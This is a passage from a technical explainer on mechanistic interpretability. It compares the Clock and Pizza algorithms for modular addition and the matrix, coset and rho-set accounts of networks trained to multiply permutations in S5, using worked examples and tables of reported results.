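A close match between centred logits thus constrains the part of the last hidden state that affects the answers, up to a linear map, but it constrains earlier layers very little. In Khilar's toy network, whose inputs occupy 8 of 64 dimensions, the 2,048 weights in an early layer's first matrix could change in 1,792 independent ways without altering any output. He also added two neurons that cancel each other, and the outputs again stayed the same to within rounding error. The extra pair is more than a relabelling, because ablating one of the two neurons would change the output.

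By contrast, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that hidden states in earlier layers can also be nearly identifiable, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if the later layers roughly preserve distances. If these layers locally stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the remaining discrepancy is proportional to √(2L + L²). Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to test, although some common training methods push networks towards it.

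In modular addition, the early layers do not share the structure of the logits. The pairs (0, 5) and (2, 3) start as different points, because the first step represents a and b separately, and end with almost the same logits. Somewhere in between, the network has to merge all 113 pairs that share a sum, but we cannot tell from the logits where or how it does so.

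## Can two algorithms for modular addition be told apart by their logits?

The rotation algorithm merges the input pairs that share a sum by multiplying sines and cosines. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a method that takes an average instead. They named the rotation algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place a and b on a circle and score the candidate answers the same way at the end, so only the middle step differs.

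### Multiplying and averaging

At a frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, both algorithms start from the points (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)). The Clock multiplies their coordinates and combines the products, using the angle-addition identities, to get the point (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))). The logit of answer c is the dot product of this point with (cos(wc), sin(wc)), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

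The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. Its coordinates X and Y are

X = (cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

Y = (sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, hence the name. But the line lies at half the angle we want, and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, because cos(w(a − b)/2) can be negative. Absolute values fix both problems. They remove the sign, and they double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t:

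|X| − |Y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

(|X + Y| − |X − Y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b))

The same dot product as before then gives the Pizza's logit, |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but they can only approximate a product. In a transformer, the attention layer can multiply because it takes a weighted average of the inputs' vectors, with weights that it calculates from the same inputs.

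For 1 + 3 on a clock, with p = 12 and k = 1, the inputs are at 30° and 90°, or (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1). The Clock multiplies them to get (−0.5, 0.87), at 120°, which is the position of 4. The Pizza's midpoint is (0.43, 0.75), at 60° and 0.87 from the centre. The absolute values turn it into (−0.32, 0.61), at about 117°, and the nearest answer is again 4.

The table gives the logits from the two formulas for four pairs whose sum is 4 on the clock.

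| Pair | Distance from midpoint to centre | Clock logits of 3, 4, 5 | Pizza logits of 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 0.87, 1, 0.87 | 0.87, 1, 0.87 |
| 1 + 3 | 0.87 | 0.87, 1, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.87, 0.75 |
| 0 + 4 | 0.5 | 0.87, 1, 0.87 | 0.43, 0.5, 0.43 |
| 5 + 11 | 0 | 0.87, 1, 0.87 | 0, 0, 0 |

The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the Pizza algorithm cannot compute their sum from it. When p is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get very small logits. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others.

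### How well the wrong formula fits

At each frequency, the Pizza's logit is the Clock's multiplied by r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on the input pair (a, b) but not on the answer. With K frequencies, both logit tables are therefore built from the same 2K answer directions, so we can't tell the algorithms apart by the rank of the table or by these directions. Both tables are already centred.

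Suppose the true logits are r cos(v), with v = w(a + b − c), and a researcher fits β cos(v) to them by least squares. If the angles w(a − b)/2 and v are uniform and independent, the best β is the average of r, which is 2/π or about 0.64. The share of variance that the fit explains is

(average of r)² / (average of r²) = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

Ideal Clock logits explain 81% of the variance of ideal Pizza logits, and vice versa. Adding frequencies doesn't improve the fit, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated and 19% of the variance at each frequency remains unexplained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also obtained 81% in both directions from synthetic tables.

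An explained variance of 81% could easily be mistaken for evidence of the Clock. The same paper fitted the Clock formula to networks trained on addition modulo 31 with a range of training methods. For most of them, the formula explained only 42% to 68% of the logit variance, which is less than it explains for a perfect Pizza. Yet these networks showed no sign of the Pizza, since adding its formula to the fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for a synthetic Pizza table. Measuring how much a rival formula improves the fit is therefore more informative than measuring the favoured formula's fit alone.

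### What separated two trained networks

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight, so its attention layer could only add their vectors. The researchers kept one circle at a time in Model A's embedding, the table of vectors that represent the input numbers, and compared the resulting logits with the Clock and Pizza formulas. For each of three circles, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%.

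The clearest logit evidence in "The Clock and the Pizza" comes from the correct answer alone. When c = a + b, the cosine in both formulas equals 1, so the Clock predicts the same logit for every pair, while the Pizza predicts a logit that falls as a and b move apart on the circle. Model A's correct logits clearly depended on a − b, and Model B's did not.

Zhong and colleagues measured this with a quantity they called distance irrelevance. It is the standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and then divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

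An ideal Pizza scores 0, because its correct logit depends only on a − b. An ideal Clock's score is undefined, because its correct logit never varies and the ratio becomes 0/0. A high score therefore reflects variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in Model B, they found that its correct logits varied with a + b. They suspected an imperfect final step was the cause.

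"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares gradients, which measure how quickly a logit changes as the numbers in an input's embedding change. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients for a and b are identical. The Clock's gradients point in directions separated by an angle of w(a − b). Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and it was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A's score is weak evidence of what it learned, because constant attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric by design. Model B's score is well above that of an ideal Clock, which would be about 0 because the cosine of w(a − b) averages to zero over all pairs.

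In their last test, circle isolation, they replaced the network's embedding with an approximation that kept only some of its principal components, the directions in which the embedding varies most. Two components usually make up one circle. With only one circle kept, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm.

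| Measure | Model A | Model B | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | Logits only |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | Gradients at the embedding |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% | An edited embedding |

Only the pattern of correct logits and distance irrelevance are computed from outputs alone. The 75% and 99% figures also come from logits, but those of an edited network rather than the original.

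Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate attention strengths. As attention became stronger, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like scores, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They suggested that some networks near the boundary run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The analysis covered only the 34% of their one-layer transformers that had circular embeddings.

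### How the neurons double the angle

The absolute-value formula is a simplification, since trained networks use hundreds of ReLU neurons to double the angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work together in networks with constant attention. Each neuron mainly uses one frequency and has its own phase φ, a fixed shift of the angle. Its input is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), scaled by cos(w(a − b)/2). The neuron applies ReLU to this input and adds the result to the logit for answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ), whose phase is twice the input phase.

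If the phases are spread evenly, summing over the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve. Leaving out the scale factor, the area is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Restoring the size of the scale factor gives the Pizza's logit. In the network they studied most closely, the sum over real neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size. They also proved from the weights, without running every input, that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. That is loose, but still smaller than the integral itself.

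In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, and found the same doubled phases and a nearly even spread of phases at every frequency. When they replaced ReLU with |x|, x² or x⁴ without retraining, the network still answered every pair correctly. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. The network therefore relies on the even part of the activation function, which has the same value at x and −x.

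Squaring makes the algebra easy. A single neuron that squares its input contributes cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)), plus terms that depend on its phase. He, Wang and colleagues describe the network as a majority vote, because the phase terms cancel across many neurons and the shared signal remains. That signal equals

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

So the network also somewhat raises the logits for the answers 2a and 2b, which are 2 and 6 for 1 + 3. Summed over all frequencies, the logits have a peak at the right answer and false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. Softmax nearly eliminates the false peaks if the logits are large enough.

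Squaring gives another example of a good fit to the wrong formula. By the same calculation as before, the Pizza formula, with its absolute value, explains 96% of the variance of these squared-cosine logits, while the Clock formula explains 67%.

### An averaging network with the Clock's logits

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their constant-attention network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%. Judging by the logits alone would suggest that the network was running the Clock, even though its attention layer could only add.

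To find out why, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the logits that came through the absolute-value part, the ranking reversed, with 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock. The rest of the explanation lies in a weaker second frequency that most neurons also carry, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) = −½ cos(w(2a − c)) − ½ cos(w(2b − c))

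This term is largest for inputs on opposite sides of the circle, where cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so it raises the logit of the right answer most where the Pizza's own signal vanishes. The right-hand side shows that the term also lowers the logits of 2a and 2b, the false peaks that He, Wang and colleagues derived.

The second frequency brings the logits closer to the Clock's. If it has a weight of 0.4, the Pizza's factor becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 0.4 cos(w(a − b)), which stays between 0.40 and 0.71, while the original factor ranges from 0 to 1. The Clock then explains 98.8% of the variance and the Pizza 84%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

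This also resolves an apparent conflict with Zhong and colleagues, whose Model A had the same constant attention but matched the Pizza at 99%. Isolating one circle removes the circle at double the frequency, which supplies the correction. Zhong and colleagues had seen these extra circles in Model A and called them "accompanying pizzas", but doubted that they mattered much for the predictions because the extra circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy.

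This correction should affect distance irrelevance less than it affects variance explained. The corrected factor still depends only on a − b, so an ideal network of this kind would still score 0. But in a real network the dependence on a − b is weaker, and other variation in the correct logits could more easily hide it.

No measure based on logits can tell the two algorithms apart in every case. When p is odd, the Pizza's midpoint is never exactly at the centre, so a later layer could rescale each pair's doubled point to a length of 1. The network's logits would then be exactly the Clock's, but the network would still have computed them by averaging, and changing the midpoint inside it would still change its answers.

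### One algorithm at a higher level of description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different algorithms, because both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number on a clock labelled 0 to 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. The numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 meet the first condition, and 0, 4 and 8 meet the second, so the number must be 4. Each of these two sets is a coset, here made by adding a fixed number to all the multiples of 3 or of 4.

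A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the ordinary theorem does not simplify the problem. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that one frequency places close together on its circle. At frequency 17, for example, adding 7 to a number moves it one place around the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 59. The numbers 3, 10 and 17 are therefore neighbours and form an approximate coset. A neuron at this frequency fires when the answer is likely to be in such a group. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the number that gets strong support from every frequency.

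They trained feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers, a much wider range than earlier work covered. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts for a clear gap between right and wrong answers. In many networks, replacing first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves kept accuracy at 100%. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

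This is good evidence that the networks share a general strategy. It does not settle whether a given network multiplies or averages, and McCracken and colleagues don't claim that it does. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of connected points that can be implemented with different data structures. They explicitly allow that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features.

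The higher-level description is also quite permissive, because any arc of the circle on which a cosine is positive counts as an approximate coset. They note in their proof that every sinusoidal neuron meets the condition, so the description's empirical content is mostly that the neurons are sinusoidal. Knowing that a network averaged would let someone predict which pairs it would get wrong after circle isolation, but knowing only that it used approximate cosets would not.

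Later papers differ on whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of modular multiplication, credits the approximate Chinese remainder account with unifying all the known addition algorithms, but also cites the Pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still treats the Clock and the Pizza as alternatives and tests for each. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different levels of description.

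A follow-up by much of the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), is a more direct challenge. It examined the values entering the first layer of ReLU neurons. For a single frequency, these points should form a circle in a Clock, because each sum has a single position, but fill a disc in a Pizza. The team downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and found a disc in both, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variance in the group of neurons plotted for each network. They concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

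That conclusion is slightly too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive a term in a + b, so attention supplies some multiplication. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separated the two designs, but the typical gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between them. The conclusion does fit Model B's gradient score of 33%, since an ideal Clock would score about 0.

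High distance irrelevance has another possible explanation. A feed-forward network that receives a and b through separate weights can shift the two angles by different amounts in each neuron. Averaging over many neurons removes the dependence on a − b, so the logits approach cos(w(a + b − c)) without any attention. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are of this type and had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 is also on the Clock's side, although the values entering its first ReLU layer form the Pizza's disc.

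## Why did three research teams explain the same permutation network differently?

The Clock and the Pizza differ in one step of a shared algorithm. Researchers disagreed more widely about small networks that multiply permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) copied their set-up and concluded that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then argued that each team had described part of a third algorithm. Comparing logits could not show which explanation was right, because all three algorithms produce similar logits, and in the simplest case two of them give identical predictions.

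### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of positions. Three positions have six permutations: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Here 312 means position 1 goes to 3, position 2 goes to 1, and position 3 goes to 2. The identity permutation, 123, moves nothing.

To multiply a by b, apply b first and then a. If a = 213 and b = 321, position 1 goes to 3 and stays there, position 2 stays put and then goes to 1, and position 3 goes to 1 and then to 2. So ab = 312. Multiplying in the other order gives 231, so order matters, unlike in addition. Every permutation a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of multiplication a group, and this one is S3. The rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle form the same group, which *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses as its introductory example.

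A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The permutations that leave position 3 unchanged, 123 and 213, form one. Multiplying both on the left by 321 gives the left coset 321 and 231, which both send 3 to 1. Multiplying both on the right by 321 gives the right coset 321 and 312, which both send 1 to 3. The left cosets of this subgroup therefore sort permutations by where they send 3, and the right cosets sort them by which position they send to 3.

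Another subgroup consists of the even permutations 123, 231 and 312, which are made from an even number of swaps. Its only other coset consists of the three odd permutations.

### Irreducible representations and characters

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that the product of two elements is assigned the product of their matrices: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). The most obvious representation of S3 uses 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which rearrange the coordinates of a vector just as the permutations rearrange positions. A permutation matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for each position the permutation leaves fixed, so its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the number of fixed positions.

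These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. A suitable change of coordinates splits each one into a 1 × 1 block equal to 1 and a 2 × 2 block that rotates or reflects the triangle. The 2 × 2 blocks cannot be split further, so they form an irreducible representation, called the standard representation. S3 has two other irreducible representations, which assign a single number to each permutation. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

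The character χ(g) of a group element g is the trace of its matrix. Changing coordinates does not affect a trace, so the standard character is the number of fixed positions minus 1.

| Element of S3 | How many | Fixed positions | Sign character | Standard character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap of two positions | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rotation of all three | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

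Characters are useful for scoring answers because the character of a d-dimensional representation is never more than d, and it equals d only when the matrix is the identity matrix.

### The S5 network

The networks in dispute multiply permutations of five positions. These permutations form the group S5, which has 120 elements, so there are 14,400 input pairs and 1,728,000 logits in total. S5 has seven irreducible representations: the trivial one, the sign, the standard one of dimension 4, the standard one multiplied by the sign, two of dimension 5, and one of dimension 6.

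Chughtai and colleagues trained their network on 40% of the pairs. It looks up one vector for a and another for b, in separate tables because order matters. A linear map feeds both vectors into 128 ReLU neurons, and an unembedding matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 120 logits. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then applies ReLU to the sum. The three accounts differ over what these numbers are and how the neurons work together.

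### The matrix account

In the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, the network first converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some irreducible representation. The ReLU layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The unembedding matrix stores ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate answer c, and the logit is the trace of the product:

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = χ(abc⁻¹)

When c = ab, the permutation abc⁻¹ is the identity and the character is at its maximum. A network can easily compute the last step, because the trace of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of one, with the entries of the other as weights. In modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

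A network can run the algorithm for several representations at once and add up their characters. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the centred logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the sign character, 0.767 with the standard character and zero with the others. Different irreducible characters are uncorrelated over the whole table, so the shares of variance they explain can be added. The total, 0.509² + 0.767², is about 0.85, consistent with the 84.8% that the researchers reported.

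The sign character cannot identify the answer by itself, since 60 permutations share each sign. Under the standard character, the right answer scores 4 and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. The correlations imply that the network gives the sign character about two thirds the weight of the standard one. Adding the sign character at that weight raises the right answer's score to 4.66 and leaves no wrong answer above 1.66, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

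The network's weights also fitted the account. The input tables had rank 17 (16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and 1 for the sign) out of a possible 120, and the sign and standard representations explained almost all of their variance. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, and their ablations supported the account.

Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is weakest on the multiplication step. Terms in ρ(ab) made up only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons devoted to the standard representation, against 39.6% for terms in ρ(a) and 37.1% for terms in ρ(b). The team worked out how the neurons multiply for only one representation, the sign representation, where the product of two signs s and t equals 1 − |s − t|. ReLU neurons can compute that absolute value, as they do in the Pizza algorithm. All three teams agree that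 the networks multiply signs, which amounts to tracking the two cosets of the even permutations, but they disagree about the rest of the mechanism.

The 84.8% was also unusually high. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks of this design on S5 for their comparison of groups, and the characters explained 39%, 85%, 60% and 59% of the logit variance. They attributed the shortfall to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate a matrix product and leave other terms in the logits. That explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any residual.

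### The coset account

Stander and colleagues found their explanation by plotting the inputs to individual neurons. One neuron's input from the left permutation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a 20-element subgroup. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could test every neuron against all of them. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, they divided each neuron's variance within cosets by its total variance. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of neurons, and for most of these it was below one millionth.

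One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. It tests whether the product ab sends position 5 to position 1. Suppose b sends position 5 to position k, and a sends position j to position 1. Then ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when k = j. The neuron receives these numbers:

| Position (j for a, k for b) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from b | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

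The sum is 2(k − j), which is zero exactly when ab sends 5 to 1. For example, if b sends 5 to 4 and a sends 2 to 1, the neuron receives 2 + 2 = 4 and fires. If b sends 5 to 2 and a sends 4 to 1, it receives −2 − 2 = −4 and stays silent. So whenever the neuron fires, ab does not send 5 to 1. Silence doesn't show that it does, because the neuron is silent for 15 of the 25 combinations of j and k, and ab sends 5 to 1 in only five of those 15.

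A partner neuron with all the signs reversed covers the cases the first neuron misses. Together the two neurons output 2|k − j|, which is zero only when ab sends 5 to 1. When either fires, the unembedding weights lower the logits of the 24 answers that send 5 to 1, relative to the rest. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting position and destination, and together they determine the permutation.

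In the example, the number from a depends only on which position a sends to 1, so it is constant on the right cosets of the subgroup that fixes 1. The number from b depends only on where b sends 5, so it is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes 5. Other neurons use other subgroups in the same way.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign. They also found that neurons testing for the same coset had similar unembedding weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups only had the same form, such as those fixing 1 and fixing 2, even though such neurons often share an irreducible representation. This suggests that the network groups neurons by coset, which the matrix account does not predict.

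They did find that the logits correlate with characters, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported. They explained this correlation by proposing that the network in effect counts how many cosets ab and c share, and that this count also correlates with a character.

### When counting and traces agree

The clearest case uses the subgroups that each fix one position. Two permutations are in the same left coset of the subgroup fixing position i exactly when they send i to the same place. Counting the cosets that ab and c share is therefore the same as counting the positions where they agree.

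If ab and c both send i to the same place, then c⁻¹ab sends i back to itself. The number of agreements is thus the number of fixed positions of c⁻¹ab, which is the trace of its permutation matrix. The permutation matrix splits into the trivial and standard representations, so its trace is 1 plus the standard character. Finally, tr(XY) = tr(YX) for any square matrices X and Y, so moving c⁻¹ to the other end leaves the character unchanged:

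number of agreements = 1 + χ(c⁻¹ab) = 1 + χ(abc⁻¹)

In the S3 example, a = 213 and b = 321, so the product is 312. The two methods score the six candidate answers as follows.

| Candidate answer c | Agreements with 312 | Trace | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 3 | 2 | 0.664 |
| 132, 213, 321 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 123, 231 | 0 | −1 | 0.033 |

The scores are 3, 1 and 0 by counting and 2, 0 and −1 by trace. Each counting score is 1 higher than the matching trace score, so softmax gives identical probabilities. The same is true in S5, where the right answer gets 5 by counting and 4 by trace. Even a perfect correlation with the standard character is therefore not evidence for the matrix account over this version of the coset account.

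In this ideal case, the accounts also agree more about the network's internals than the dispute suggests. The 25 facts of the form "ab sends i to j" are the entries of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of ab. This matrix contains the standard representation of ab in other coordinates, so it is unsurprising that Chughtai and colleagues could extract ρ(ab) from the neurons. A network could compute these entries by multiplying and adding those of two other matrices, or by comparing positions as the neuron above does, and the accounts still disagree about how this network does it.

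The trained circuits are more complicated than this. The pair of neurons above outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on how far apart j and k are, rather than one of two values. Many networks also use several kinds of subgroup, and all of them add the sign. Stander and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for some of this. If a coset count involves only the trivial representation and one other irreducible representation ρ, it equals a constant plus tr(Mρ(g)) for some fixed matrix M, where g is the identity when c = ab. When M is a multiple of the identity matrix, the trace is a multiple of the character. The further M is from such a multiple, the more weakly the count correlates with the character.

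### The ρ-set account

Wu and colleagues studied networks of the same design and found that the neurons fit together in a pattern that depends on what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. The three corners of an equilateral triangle are a ρ-set for the standard representation of S3, because every rotation or reflection of the triangle sends corners to corners. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on S4, the permutations of four positions.

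A ρ-set circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair (u, u′) of vectors in the set, and all of its neurons share a single direction v. The circuit's contribution to the logit of answer c is

−Σ uᵀρ(c)u′ · ReLU(uᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)u′)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The neuron compares two numbers. One is the component along u of the vector v after a has moved it. The other is the component along v of the vector u′ after b has moved it. If the first number is larger, the neuron fires, and it lowers the logit of each answer c according to how closely c moves u′ towards u.

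The neuron from the coset account fits this formula exactly. For S5, we can describe v by five numbers, v₁ to v₅, one per position, that sum to zero. The neuron for positions 1 and 5 receives vⱼ from a and −vₖ from b. Choosing 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 gives the numbers in the table above.

The formula also explains what both earlier teams saw in individual neurons. The number uᵀρ(a)v is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a), so each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. The number also depends only on where a⁻¹ sends u within the ρ-set. It therefore takes at most five values when the set has five vectors, and it is constant on cosets of the subgroup that leaves u unchanged, as Stander and colleagues found.

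Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function on the group with both properties must have the form uᵀρ(a)v, with u in a ρ-set. The two earlier observations together therefore already imply their description of a single input weight of a single neuron. Their account adds how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and how the neurons relate to one another.

### Why the right answer wins

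Since a and b only rearrange the vectors in the ρ-set, we can relabel the pairs in the sum and rewrite it as

−Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)u′ · ReLU(vᵀ(u − u′))

The logit now depends only on the permutation r = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Then ρ(r) leaves every vector unchanged, and the products uᵀu′ are largest when u = u′. The ReLU term is zero for these pairs, so they don't lower the logit. This argument is heuristic, but Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest logit in circuits for the standard representation.

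For that representation the formula becomes much simpler. A permutation of the five numbers vᵢ does not change their sum, so the increases and decreases cancel and each ReLU can be replaced by half an absolute value. Apart from a constant, the logit is

−½ Σᵢ |v_r(i) − vᵢ|

where r(i) is the place to which r sends position i. We can picture the five positions as points on a line. The logit falls by half the total distance that r moves them, and if all five points are different, only the identity costs nothing.

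Three or more points on a line cannot all be equally far apart. If they could, this formula would count disagreements between ab and c, and the logits would match the standard character up to scale and shift. In the S3 example, with points at 1, 0 and −1, the right answer, 312, gets a logit of 0, while 132 and 321 get −1 and the other three get −2. The standard character explains 80% of the variance of these logits. For S5, it explains 53% when the points are evenly spaced and at most 57% for any spacing.

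This explains the poor fits in S5 better than imprecise multiplication does. If a network with evenly spaced points also adds the sign character, weighted so that the closest wrong answers of each sign tie, the two characters explain 58% of the logit variance. Chughtai and colleagues measured 59% in three networks that had learned only the sign and standard representations, one of this design and two transformers.

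The same explanation doesn't fit their main network. There, the standard character explains about 79% of the variance left after removing the sign's share. A single circuit built on the five vectors and one direction can't produce that much, but neurons with several different directions could, because adding distances along several lines makes the points more equally spaced overall.

### What the earlier accounts left out

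Wu and colleagues argue that Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Knowing that a neuron uses some weighted sum of the 16 entries of ρ(a) does not identify the weights, and the weights determine whether the neurons can compute the product. In the ρ-set account, the weights form a rank-one matrix, which two vectors specify completely.

They criticize the coset account for allowing too many different weights. In the worked example, any five distinct numbers from a, with matching numbers of opposite sign from b, would cancel exactly when ab sends 5 to 1. But if the numbers were very close together, the neuron would barely respond to wrong products. The coset account also requires the output weights to be lower for one coset than for the others, but doesn't fix their values. It also omits the bias that the networks in Wu and colleagues' study add to the logits.

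Cosets also do not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation. For example, one subgroup of S5 allows permutations within the first three positions and within the last two. Stander and colleagues calculated that the function marking its members, after removing its mean, is 55.6% standard representation and 44.4% a five-dimensional one. They said they could not explain why trained neurons avoid such mixtures.

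He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since partly explained this in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They analysed a simplified network that squares its neurons' inputs, is trained on every pair and starts with very small logits. They proved that training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (with its complex conjugate, if that is different), and that the neuron's weights in that representation have rank one. The output weights also become proportional to a product of the two sets of input weights, a relation that Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks. But for groups in which order matters, the theorem treats each neuron separately, so it does not show that the neurons together form a complete ρ-set circuit.

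The size of the ρ-sets helps explain which representations networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have dimension 4. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the product has ten, so a complete circuit needs 100. For the six-dimensional representation, the smallest ρ-set has 20 vectors, and a complete circuit would need 400 neurons. None of 50 networks with 128 neurons learned that representation.

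The match isn't perfect. One of the five-dimensional representations would need 12² = 144 neurons for a complete circuit, yet some of the 50 networks learned it. Those networks must have used an incomplete circuit or some other method.

### How many networks the account covers

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and inspected their weights. The ρ-set account failed in 45 of the networks and may describe the other 55. In some of the failures, the direction v varied from neuron to neuron, and in others the circuit lacked some of the pairs of vectors. In either case, the sum cannot be rewritten in terms of a⁻¹cb⁻¹ alone. The networks with varying directions also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a poorer solution.

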